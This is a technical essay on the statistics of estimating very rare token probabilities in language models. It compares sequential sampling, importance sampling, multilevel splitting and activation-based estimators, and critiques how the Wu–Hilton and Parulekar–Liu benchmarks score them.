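A theorem that bounds the error for one model, one input distribution and one token does not need a rarity parameter. Several such theorems exist. They differ in how much the user has to know about the model beforehand, and the one that requires no such knowledge takes as much computation as naive sampling.

### Sampling until enough successes

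Naive sampling takes about $100/q$ draws for 10% accuracy, where $q$ is the probability that the model outputs the target token, so choosing the number of draws in advance requires knowing $q$. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross avoid this by fixing the number of successes instead. Their rule draws inputs until the model has output the target token 1,167 times, then divides the successes by the draws. For every $q$, this estimate is within 10% of $q$ with at least 95% probability.

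Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, reduced the number of successes needed from 1,167 to 388. Each draw adds a random amount, exponentially distributed with mean 1, to a running total $R$. Sampling stops at the $k$th success, and the estimate is $\hat q = (k-1)/R$. The amount added between one success and the next is exponential with mean exactly $1/q$, so the distribution of $\hat q/q$ depends only on $k$ and is the same for $q = 1/2$ as for $q = 10^{-9}$.

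A direct calculation gives a relative variance of $1/(k-2)$, which is a relative error of about 5% for $k = 388$. This doesn't depend on $q$, so this version of naive sampling has bounded relative error along any family of problems. But the standard definition of bounded relative error ignores computing time, and the rule takes $k/q$ draws on average, or $3.9 \times 10^{11}$ at $q = 10^{-9}$.

Huber also proves that, for the same accuracy, any method that uses only a stream of successes and failures and works for every $q$ up to 1/2 needs at least about $84/q$ draws on average, so methods of this kind can't do much better. A later rule in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) is faster only when the probability is bounded away from zero, so it doesn't help with rare tokens.

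If the budget runs out before the first success, the draws still give an upper bound on $q$. After 65,536 draws without the target token, $q$ is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence. This is a guarantee about one model, though a weak one when the concern is a probability of $10^{-9}$.

### A cap on the weights

Huber points out that the method works for any random variable between 0 and 1, so it can be used with importance sampling. If someone can prove that no triggering string has a weight above $C$, each weighted draw $Y$ can be followed by a coin toss that lands heads with probability $Y/C$. The overall probability of heads is $q/C$, so the rule needs $kC/q$ draws on average instead of $k/q$.

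For $\Pr(Z > 5)$ with proposal $N(5,1)$, the largest weight in the event occurs at $z = 5$ and is $e^{-12.5}$, or 13 times $q$. The rule therefore stops after about 5,000 draws on average, compared with 1.4 billion for naive sampling, and the guarantee is exact at this one threshold.

The dominating points of Bai and colleagues give such a cap for small piecewise linear networks. Their bound on the likelihood ratio holds at every threshold, and they need the limit only to show how quickly $q$ falls compared with the bound. In the two-sided example, with dominating points at 5 and $-5.5$, the cap gives a sample size of about 9,500 draws.

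For a language model, it is hard to find a cap on the weights $p(x)/g(x)$ that improves on naive sampling. A cap that covers all strings is easy to find but doesn't help. If the proposal covers every string that $D$ can produce, the weights average to 1 under the proposal, so at least one string has a weight of 1 or more. The cap must then be at least 1, which keeps the number of samples required at $k/q$ or higher. To beat naive sampling, someone has to prove that the strings with large weights don't trigger $t$, which depends on the network.

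*An optimal $(\epsilon,\delta)$-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) requires only a known upper bound on the relative standard deviation of a draw, but that bound also depends on $q$ and on which strings trigger the token.

### The Kullback–Leibler sample size

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, tie the number of draws to the mismatch between the proposal $g$ and the ideal proposal $g^*$, which is $D$ restricted to the triggering strings. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $g$ from $g^*$:

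$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x g^*(x)\,\ln\frac{g^*(x)}{g(x)}.$$

This is zero when $g = g^*$, and it grows as $g$ neglects strings that are likely under $g^*$. Let $W = \ln\big(g^*(X)/g(X)\big)$ for a string $X$ drawn from $g^*$, so that KL is the mean of $W$. Their theorem for rare events has two halves, which hold for every $t \ge 0$:

- With $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}+t}$ draws,
$$\mathbb E\left|\frac{\hat q}{q} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(W > \mathrm{KL} + t/2)}.$$
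- With $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}-t}$ draws, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,
$$\Pr\big(\hat q \ge (1-\delta)q\big) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr(W \le \mathrm{KL} - t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

If $W$ stays close to its mean, about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws are both sufficient and necessary, since the expected error is small with many more draws and the estimate is very probably too low with many fewer. The theorem applies to one distribution, one proposal and one event, and does not require any quantity to tend to zero.

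Naive sampling provides an easy check of the threshold. With $g = D$, the ratio $g^*(x)/g(x)$ equals $1/q$ for every triggering string, so $W$ is constant, $\mathrm{KL} = \ln(1/q)$ and the threshold is $1/q$ draws, which yield one success on average. The bound is too loose to set a sample size for a stated accuracy. It guarantees an expected error of 10% only after $10{,}000/q$ draws, whereas the variance formula gives a 10% relative error after $100/q$. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they made no attempt to optimise the bounds.

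For $\Pr(Z > 5)$ with proposal $N(5,1)$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $12.5 - 5z$, and the mean of $Z$ given $Z > 5$ is about 5.187. So

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln(1/q) + 12.5 - 5 \times 5.187 \approx 15.07 + 12.5 - 25.93 \approx 1.63,$$

and $e^{1.63}$ is about 5. Five draws are enough for an order of magnitude, since about half of them land in the event and their average has a relative error of about 107%. An error of 10% still takes 570 draws.

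The two-sided example, again with $N(5,1)$ as the proposal, shows why $W$ has to stay near its mean. $W$ is near 1.6 in the right-hand region but near 56 in the left-hand one. Its mean is about 4.9, which suggests 140 draws, but the estimate settles about 6% too low and stays there until the sample is large enough to contain a left-hand draw, at around $2 \times 10^{25}$. This is consistent with the theorem, whose first half allows an error of about 50% for any realistic sample because the square-root term stays at 0.5. *Beyond exponential tilting*, the October 2026 work on fixed thresholds and shrinking noise, drops the square root for rare events, which reduces the allowed error to about 12%.

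The same work calculates KL for a Gaussian proposal shifted to the most likely point of the event. As the noise shrinks, the KL-based and variance-based sample sizes grow at the same rate, and for a flat boundary the KL-based size is $2/e$, or about 74%, of the variance-based one. The variance of $W$ converges to a constant, so the threshold is sharp up to a constant factor. These are again results about a family, which the theorem doesn't require but a formula for KL usually does.

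### What a sample that is too small estimates

Choi and Glynn study what the estimate means when there are too few draws. They consider the probability that the average of $m$ independent variables falls in a region $A$, which decreases exponentially in $m$, and take $n = e^{rm}$ draws for a fixed rate $r$. A sample of this size reaches only the part of $A$ that the proposal is likely enough to produce in $n$ draws. They prove that the estimate approximates the probability of that part on an exponential scale. The estimate is too low for small $r$ and rises to the true value as $r$ increases. The sample size at which it reaches the true value agrees with the one Chatterjee and Diaconis found independently.

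To measure accuracy at a given sample size, they define the logarithmic relative accuracy,

$$\mathrm{LRA}(r) = \lim_{m\to\infty} -\frac1m \ln\left|\frac{\hat q}{q} - 1\right|,$$

so the relative error shrinks roughly like $e^{-m\,\mathrm{LRA}(r)}$. The usual Monte Carlo error, proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, corresponds to $r/2$. They prove that $\mathrm{LRA}(r) = r/2$ for every $r$ exactly when the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

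One of their examples is an average of $m$ standard normal variables that is above 1 or below $-1.2$, with a proposal centred on 1. Their formula has three stages here. Taking $q = 10^{-9}$ and ignoring factors that are not exponential in $m$:

| Number of draws | Relative error with the proposal centred on 1 |
|---|---|
| Up to about $10^{8}$ | Falls like $1/\sqrt n$, as the right-hand part becomes more precise |
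| $10^{8}$ to about $10^{44}$ | Stuck near $10^{-4}$, the share of the left-hand part |
| Above $10^{44}$ | Falls again, as left-hand draws appear |

Naive sampling overtakes this estimator at about $10^{17}$ draws. Choi and Glynn conclude that the better method depends on the budget and the required accuracy, and the one-sided proposal is the better choice here if an error of 1% is acceptable.

LRA is defined only in the limit as $m$ goes to infinity and the probability tends to zero. A fixed network has no $m$, and the factors left out of the table could be large. But the explanation behind the formula makes sense for a single model. If a proposal favours strings that trigger $t$ in one way, a sample of ordinary size estimates the probability that $t$ is triggered in that way.

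### Splitting with exact conditional draws

For splitting, there is an exact variance formula for one event, under two conditions. The algorithm keeps $N$ inputs, called particles, and raises their scores step by step:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from $D$ and compute a score for each, such as the margin.
2. Remove the input with the lowest score $s$ and replace it with a fresh draw from $D$, conditioned on a score above $s$.
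3. Repeat until every score is above zero, counting the replacements $J$.
4. Report $\hat q = (1 - 1/N)^J$.

The last step works because removing the lowest of $N$ inputs cuts off, on average, about $1/N$ of the remaining probability.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, simplify the analysis with a change of scale. Measure each level $s$ by $u = -\ln\Pr(\text{score} > s)$, which starts at 0 and reaches $\ln(1/q)$ at the event. If the score has a continuous distribution, the value of $u$ for an input drawn from $D$ is exponential with mean 1. Exponential variables have no memory, so each replacement moves the lowest level up by the minimum of $N$ fresh exponentials, whose mean is $1/N$. The number of replacements $J$ therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/q)$. It follows that $\mathbb E[\hat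 q] = q$ and

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}{q^2} = q^{-1/N} - 1 \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{N},$$

where the approximation holds when $N$ is much larger than $\ln(1/q)$.

At $q = 10^{-9}$, a relative error of 10% requires about 2,100 particles and 45,000 draws, including replacements. That would fit within Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 model calls if each draw used one call, while naive sampling needs $10^{11}$ draws. Even at $q = 10^{-60}$, the total is about 1.9 million draws. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) shows that the estimate is approximately normal for large $N$, so a user can calculate a confidence interval for it.

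The levels inside the algorithm serve as a family of problems. They make the event rarer in small steps and end at the problem of interest, where the formula applies. The same estimator fails the asymptotic criteria when the number of particles $N$ is fixed. Its second moment is $q^{2-1/N}$, so the logarithmic ratio is $2 - 1/N$ at every $q$, and the estimator is never logarithmically efficient. But with 2,100 particles it is accurate to 10% at $q = 10^{-9}$. If $N$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1/q)$, the relative error stays bounded.

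A continuous score is the milder of the two conditions. Strings are finite in number, so their scores can't be strictly continuous. But with $10^{66}$ equally likely strings, an event of probability $10^{-9}$ contains $10^{57}$ of them, and ties in the margin should be rare. (The rank of the target token would produce ties constantly.)

The other condition is exact conditional sampling, which Bréhier and colleagues call "a severe limitation". *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) also describes it as rarely satisfied in practice. Drawing from $D$ until an input scores above $s$ would satisfy it, but each replacement would take $1/\Pr(\text{score} > s)$ attempts on average, and the whole run would take about $N/q$. For the example above, that is $2 \times 10^{12}$ draws, about 20 times more than naive sampling. The saving therefore comes entirely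 from making conditional draws with less computation than this.

The usual way to make a conditional draw is to run a Markov chain. The algorithm copies an input already above the level, makes small random changes to the copy, and rejects any change that takes it below. If the chain runs long enough, the copy becomes an independent conditional draw. In a short run, the copy still resembles the original, and the estimate is biased. Bréhier and colleagues note that these errors vanish as the number of steps goes to infinity, but they don't analyze how large the errors are after a given number of steps.

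### Splitting on fixed classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, were early to use splitting on trained networks, well before Parulekar and Liu applied it to a language model's activations. They estimate the probability that a random input violates a stated property, for example that small changes to an image do not change its classification. For this property, the score is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one. In their main setting, they keep the highest-scoring 10% of 10,000 inputs at each level, copy them to restore the total to 10,000, and move every copy by 1,000 Markov chain steps.

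One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. Naive sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed 8 of the rarest violations, but its estimates for the more common ones matched those from splitting. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for naive sampling.

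Webb and colleagues then applied splitting to image classifiers, the largest of which had about two million parameters. With 300 particles, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with naive estimates from five million draws, which took about an hour each.

This is good evidence at probabilities that naive sampling can reach. For rarer events, the main evidence is that 30 repeated runs gave almost the same answer and that estimates settled down as the chains got longer. But the runs would also agree if they all missed the same region. The number of steps mattered more for rarer events, and images with about four times as many input dimensions needed longer chains. The method also needs far more computation than the exact formula predicts. Moving 10,000 copies by 1,000 steps takes ten million model calls per level, so an event at $10^{-9}$ would need nearly $10^8$ calls instead of 45,000.

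Another difficulty is that the true probability may be zero, in which case the levels keep rising without ever reaching the event. Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and then report zero. In one experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. For strings of fixed length, a natural minimum is the probability of the least likely string. But the method may also report zero when triggering strings exist and the chain fails to reach them.

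### Unknown divergence and unknown mixing

The main objection to all this is that the quantities in the guarantees are unknown for a trained network. Chatterjee and Diaconis raise it themselves and describe their theory as "possibly not very useful from a practical point of view". To compute KL, one has to know $g^*$. Written out,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln(1/q) + \mathbb E_{g^*}[\ln L(X)],$$

and the first term is the unknown probability itself. For naive sampling the second term is zero, so finding KL is exactly the same task as finding $q$.

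Estimating KL from the importance sample doesn't help, because the estimate can't show that the sample is too small. If the weights of the successful draws are rescaled to sum to 1, the largest KL that $n$ draws can give is $\ln n$, reached when a single draw has all the weight. A sample of 65,536 draws can't give an estimate above 11.1, whatever the true KL, so the test "is $n$ at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$?" always passes when it uses the estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) turns this limit into a theorem for a fixed target and proposal. If $n$ is smaller than about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, then with probability at least one half, either the estimate of $q$ is too high by more than a chosen margin or the estimate of KL is off by more than another. In the two-sided example, an ordinary sample gives a KL estimate of about 1.6, but the true value is 4.9.

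The variance estimated from a sample has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the rule "stop when the estimated variance of the average is below a tolerance", and prove that it very probably stops by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. Some problems need far more draws than that, and on those the rule will very probably stop too early.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total. Sanz-Alonso suggests an effective sample size, $n$ divided by the exponential of the estimated KL. Both are useful warnings when a few draws dominate the average, but neither can detect a region that has produced no draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own test, in which the proposal is uniform over a very large number of points and the target puts half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the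 others. With a million points, a few thousand draws will almost certainly miss that one point. All the observed weights are then equal, so the largest is a small share of the total and the test passes.

No method that only runs the model can guarantee a small relative error for every possible model with far fewer than $1/q$ runs, however it chooses its inputs. Suppose all strings are equally likely, a random one-billionth of them trigger $t$, and the outputs on other strings give no information about which ones do. Then each input tried has a probability of $10^{-9}$ of triggering $t$, and the results of 65,536 runs will almost certainly look the same as those from a model that never outputs $t$.

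One reply is that a trained network isn't an arbitrary function, and anyone who has the model can read its parameters. A guarantee that takes less computation has to use them. The search for dominating points does so for small ReLU networks. It doesn't cover language models, but the same form of guarantee would apply to any method that could prove that the strings with large importance weights don't trigger $t$.

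A more modest reply is that one can compare two proposals without knowing KL for either. The difference between their divergences is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_1) - \mathrm{KL}(g_2) = \mathbb E_{g^*}\left[\ln\frac{g_2(X)}{g_1(X)}\right],$$

in which $q$ has cancelled. What remains is an average over triggering strings, so a representative collection of them is enough to choose the better proposal. Getting a representative collection is difficult when the token is very rare, for the reasons above.

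Checking the KL estimate is easy when naive sampling is feasible, because every success in a naive run is an exact draw from $g^*$. At $q = 10^{-6}$, a billion naive draws yield about 1,000 triggering strings, enough to estimate $q$ to within about 3%. Averaging $\ln L$ over those strings estimates KL without using samples from the proposal. In the two-sided example, about 62 of every 1,000 successes would lie on the left, and the estimate would be about 4.9 instead of 1.6. Webb and colleagues similarly checked splitting against naive estimates. Such checks are possible only for tokens common enough for naive sampling to measure their probability, so the answer is already known by the time the estimator is tested.

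## The view that estimators should be scored at a fixed budget against known answers

Someone choosing an estimator could test the candidates instead of relying on theory. They would take many tokens whose probabilities have already been measured with a huge naive sample, give every estimator the same small budget, and see which one comes closest to the measured values.

Scoring estimators at a fixed budget against known answers requires no rarity parameter and no bound on a divergence. It also covers biased estimators, such as those based on a short Markov chain or a distribution fitted to a model's activations, which the usual criteria of bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency leave out. Comparing estimates with known answers accounts for both bias and variance, including any constant factors that vanish in a limit.

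### The first testbed

Wu and Hilton built a test of this kind from three small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. The random inputs came from eight distributions, each drawing its tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal digits, and another English words in random order. Others imitate Spanish text, Python code that starts with "if", or someone screaming in capital letters.

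For each model and distribution, they ran $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and used the frequency with which the model output each token as its reference probability. They then picked 256 tokens at random from those with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For hexadecimal text, only 159 tokens qualified with the 2-layer model and 135 with the 4-layer model, so they used all of those. This gave 5,926 estimation problems in total.

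The budget of $2^{16}$ model calls is 65,536 times smaller than the one used to compute the reference values. At this budget, naive sampling would produce only 0.66 hits on average, even for a token with probability $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton therefore represented naive sampling by the best constant guess, the same for every token. To avoid tailoring their methods to the test, they developed them on four of the distributions and tried the other four only once the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets.

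### Four estimators

Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) draws the tokens independently, as $D$ does, but changes their probabilities. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ under $D$, the proposal uses

$$g_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}.$$

The score $s_i(v)$ comes from averaged gradients and approximates how much token $v$ at position $i$ raises the target logit. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the proposal follows the scores. Since the scores and the proposal depend on each other, ITGIS draws 256 batches of 256 inputs and updates the scores after each batch. ITGIS can fail when tokens matter only in combination, for example if the target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same.

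Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) allows for such combinations by scoring the whole string:

$$g(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

MHIS can't sample from this proposal directly, so it runs a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to suggest replacements. It runs 32 chains in parallel and discards the first third of each.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is a form of activation extrapolation. It runs the model on $2^{16}$ inputs and collects the activations just before the output layer. After rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, it splits each activation into a component $a$ along one chosen direction and a remainder $b$. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$, which gives $2^{32}$ synthetic activations, and reports the fraction that would produce the target token. Sorting the $a$ components lets it count the successes without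 checking every pair.

QLD's accuracy depends on $a$ and $b$ being independent, and its efficiency depends on both contributing to the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate the second condition with two independent standard normal variables. If the event is $a + b > 10\sqrt2$, QLD needs about $q^{-1/2}$ samples to get a positive estimate. If the event is $a > 10$, it needs $1/q$, the same as naive sampling. At $q = 10^{-9}$, these rates give about 32,000 and a billion samples.

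The last method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It measures the gap between the target logit and the highest logit on random inputs, then uses a formula based on the normal distribution to estimate how often the gap closes.

### The loss and the fitted correction

Squared error would barely register large relative errors in probabilities this small. Wu and Hilton therefore use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

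$$\ell(q,\hat q) = \frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for an exact answer, 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For estimates 100 times too low or too high, the losses are 94 and 3.6. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss even when the reference is a noisy count.

An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no triggering string. Wu and Hilton therefore replace each output $z$ with $az^c + b$ and choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, separately for each method and distribution. (GLD has its own fitted formula.) They score each token with constants fitted to the other tokens, which limits overfitting.

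After this correction, the loss measures how well someone who already knows the probabilities of many other tokens could infer $q$ from an estimator's output. An estimator whose answers are always 1,000 times too high would get a perfect score, because setting $a = 1/1000$ corrects them. So would an estimator that always reports $\sqrt q$, because of $c = 2$.

### The first ranking

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

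| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the two larger ones. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions.

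Scoring the methods by the squared error of the logarithm, which is easier to interpret, gave the same overall picture. For the 4-layer model, the corrected MHIS estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the best constant. This is useful, but far from the 10% accuracy targeted in the theoretical examples.

The averages hide large differences between distributions. With the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that spell out a word letter by letter ("A for American R for Return"), against 2.30 for ITGIS. On Spanish text, MHIS came third, behind ITGIS and QLD.

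QLD improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but it levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling. They conclude that the independence assumption limits QLD, since extra samples would remove the error from an uneven split between $a$ and $b$. A theorem about QLD's variance would not have shown this, because the remaining error is a bias.

The ranking compares particular algorithms, so it doesn't settle whether importance sampling is better than activation extrapolation in general. Wu and Hilton's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes its importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, as relatively simple and says that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten them.

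Any search for triggering inputs would also fail on some problems. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if one treats the outputs as random. The testbed contains no such problem, because a token qualifies only if naive sampling has already found inputs that trigger it.

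### Scoring without the correction

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in July 2026 with the same models, distributions and references. They object to the fitted correction because it requires reference probabilities, which someone with a truly rare token doesn't have. They score the raw estimates instead, using a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$\ell_\alpha(q,\hat q) = q^{\alpha-2}\int_q^{\hat q}(t-q)(t+\eta)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

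Here $\eta$ is a small positive constant, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\eta = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With $\alpha = 1.5$, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor give about the same loss, 3.0 for a factor of 10 and 16.2 for a factor of 100. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

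Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD. The search for the shortest accepting vector, which determines the direction of $a$, treated some constraints as violated even though the current point satisfied them. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in this part of the code but didn't expect them to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu report that the fix improves QLD but don't separate its effect from that of the new loss, so we can't tell how much of QLD's rise in their ranking comes from the fix.

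Their new estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), is the splitting method that uses the margin as its score. It works like the method Webb and colleagues ran on image classifiers, but on activation vectors instead of images. It starts with 2,000 vectors from real inputs, keeps about 40% of them at each level, copies those to get back to 2,000, and moves each vector by 900 Markov chain steps.

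The chain follows a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student-t with five degrees of freedom for each rescaled coordinate. GA-AMLS doesn't have to find a triggering string, so it avoids most of the zeros that importance sampling returns. But it estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the model's, and some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any string.

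For the 4-layer model, the average losses were:

| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 28 | 4,547 |

QLD now beats both importance sampling methods by a wide margin. GA-AMLS has the lowest loss when underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, but QLD does when underestimates are penalized more. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to QLD's tendency to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at $\alpha = 2$. GA-AMLS is less biased, but it sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. At $\alpha = 1.5$, its lead is much larger on the 1-layer model (17 against 67) and almost disappears on the 2-layer model (51 against 54).

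### What the zeros cost

These averages are so large mainly because some estimates are zero or close to it. At $\alpha = 2$, an estimate of zero has a loss of about $q/\eta$. Parulekar and Liu set $\eta = 3.3 \times 10^{-13}$ for this comparison, so the loss is about 3,000 for a token at $10^{-9}$ and 30 million for a token at $10^{-5}$. The choice of $\eta$ therefore strongly affects the scores of any method that often returns zero. Parulekar and Liu varied it over four orders of magnitude and found that the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD hardly changed, while the losses of the importance sampling methods fell steeply as $\eta$ grew.

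A single token can have a similar effect. QLD's average of 857 comes almost entirely from hexadecimal text, where its loss was 6,750. One estimate of zero for a token with probability $3 \times 10^{-7}$ would be enough to produce a loss of that size across the 135 tokens. On five of the other distributions, QLD's loss was between 4.1 and 5.2, as if it had overestimated every token's probability by a factor of a few hundred.

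Parulekar and Liu don't include a constant guess among their baselines, but one would have beaten every method in their table. A constant guess of $10^{-7}$ is off by at most a factor of 100 on any token in the testbed, so at $\alpha = 1.5$ its loss is at most 16.2, while the best average in the table is 28. At $\alpha = 2$, a constant guess of $10^{-5}$ has a loss of at most 8.2, while QLD's average is 857.

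The constant still isn't a good estimator, since it works only because the testbed's range is known and it gives the same answer for every token. But its performance shows that the raw estimates contain errors larger than the whole range of probabilities in the test. Wu and Hilton's correction hides these errors, whereas they make up most of Parulekar and Liu's averages. Both measurements are legitimate, and neither ranking refutes the other.

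### Token sets, costs and noisy references

The choice of tokens affects the scores too. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant is the average of the true probabilities, and its loss is

$$\ln(\text{mean of } q) - \text{mean of } \ln q.$$

The best constant estimate has a loss of about 2.4 when the tokens' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, close to the 2.5 to 2.6 that Wu and Hilton report. If the probabilities ranged only from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, the best constant would have a loss of about 0.8, lower than every average in their table. Whether a loss of 1.5 is good therefore depends on the set of tokens.

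The comparison also depends on what counts towards the budget. Wu and Hilton measure it in model calls, but ITGIS and MHIS also compute gradients, and MHIS makes 1.5 times as many calls as the others. QLD runs its $2^{16}$ inputs once and reuses them for all 256 tokens, while the importance sampling methods start again for each token.

Over 256 tokens, ITGIS makes $2^{24}$ calls, or 16.8 million. Naive sampling can share its inputs among tokens, just as QLD does. With 16.8 million calls, its relative error would be about 8% for a token of probability $10^{-5}$ and 24% at $10^{-6}$, though a token of probability $10^{-9}$ would almost never appear. Anyone who wants estimates for all 256 tokens might prefer naive sampling for the more common tokens. The testbed excludes this option by setting the budget per token.

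Counting only model calls understates how much computation GA-AMLS uses. Apart from the shared activations, it makes no full model calls. But it needs about 23 levels to reach $10^{-9}$, and each level takes 1.8 million Markov chain moves, so a single estimate evaluates the model's output layer about 41 million times. Parulekar and Liu report that GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and 3 to 7 times as long as ITGIS and MHIS. If the budget had been set in seconds instead of model calls, the importance sampling methods could have drawn several times as many samples.

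The reference probabilities also have errors. A token with a true probability of $10^{-9}$ appears about 4.3 times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its reference probability has a relative error of about 48%. The error falls to 15% at $10^{-8}$ and 5% at $10^{-7}$. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens that appeared least often, GA-AMLS no longer outperformed QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$.

Selecting tokens by their references adds a bias at the lower edge of the range. A token must appear at least five times to qualify. A token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ qualifies about 7% of the time. When it does, its reference is at least twice the true value, so a perfect estimator would seem to underestimate it.

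So far, the errors in the reference values are small compared with those of the estimators. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, reference noise would give a perfect estimator an Itakura–Saito loss of roughly 0.1, while the best averages in the first ranking are around 1.4. But an estimator with a relative error of 10% would have a loss of only 0.005, so these references could not confirm its accuracy on the rarest tokens.

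### The matching sampling principle

A fixed budget can also set a standard for theory. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes one under the name "matching sampling principle". The aim is an estimator that works from a network's parameters and a short explanation of its structure. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on a random input $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tolerance. The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its answer $\hat\mu$ must satisfy

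$$\big(\hat\mu - \mathbb E[f(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[f(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of naive sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from random samples. The Center has no formal definition of this term. It conjectures that for every architecture, some estimator meets these conditions for all parameters and every positive $\varepsilon$, if it is given a suitable explanation no longer than a constant times the number of parameters.

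This standard applies to a single fixed network and requires no rarity parameter. For rare events, however, it is very easy to meet. The variance of a yes/no output is $q(1-q)$, and an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $q^2$, so it meets the bound when

$$q^2 \le \varepsilon^2 q(1-q), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $1/\varepsilon^2 = 2^{16}$, the condition is $q \le 1/65{,}537$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. Every token in Wu and Hilton's testbed meets it. At $q = 10^{-9}$, any answer from zero to about $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ satisfies the bound, including an estimate 100 times too high. Naive sampling has a large squared error here because of the rare runs in which the event occurs, so a method can match that error and still be almost useless.

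Always answering zero doesn't satisfy the whole principle, which requires the bound to hold for every $\varepsilon$. At $q = 10^{-9}$, zero fails once $1/\varepsilon^2$ exceeds about a billion. But naive sampling starts to produce the event at about that budget, so the bound is hard to meet only at budgets where naive sampling already gives some information. A further objection, that an answer of zero isn't deduced from anything, depends on the undefined word "mechanistic", since the error bound itself does not exclude zero.

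The Alignment Research Center changed this first version because the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. In the final version, the network also receives a random context $c$, drawn after the explanation is fixed, and the bound applies to the squared error averaged over contexts. If the contexts are the target tokens of the testbed, always answering zero still meets the bound at $2^{16}$ samples, because it meets it for each token separately.

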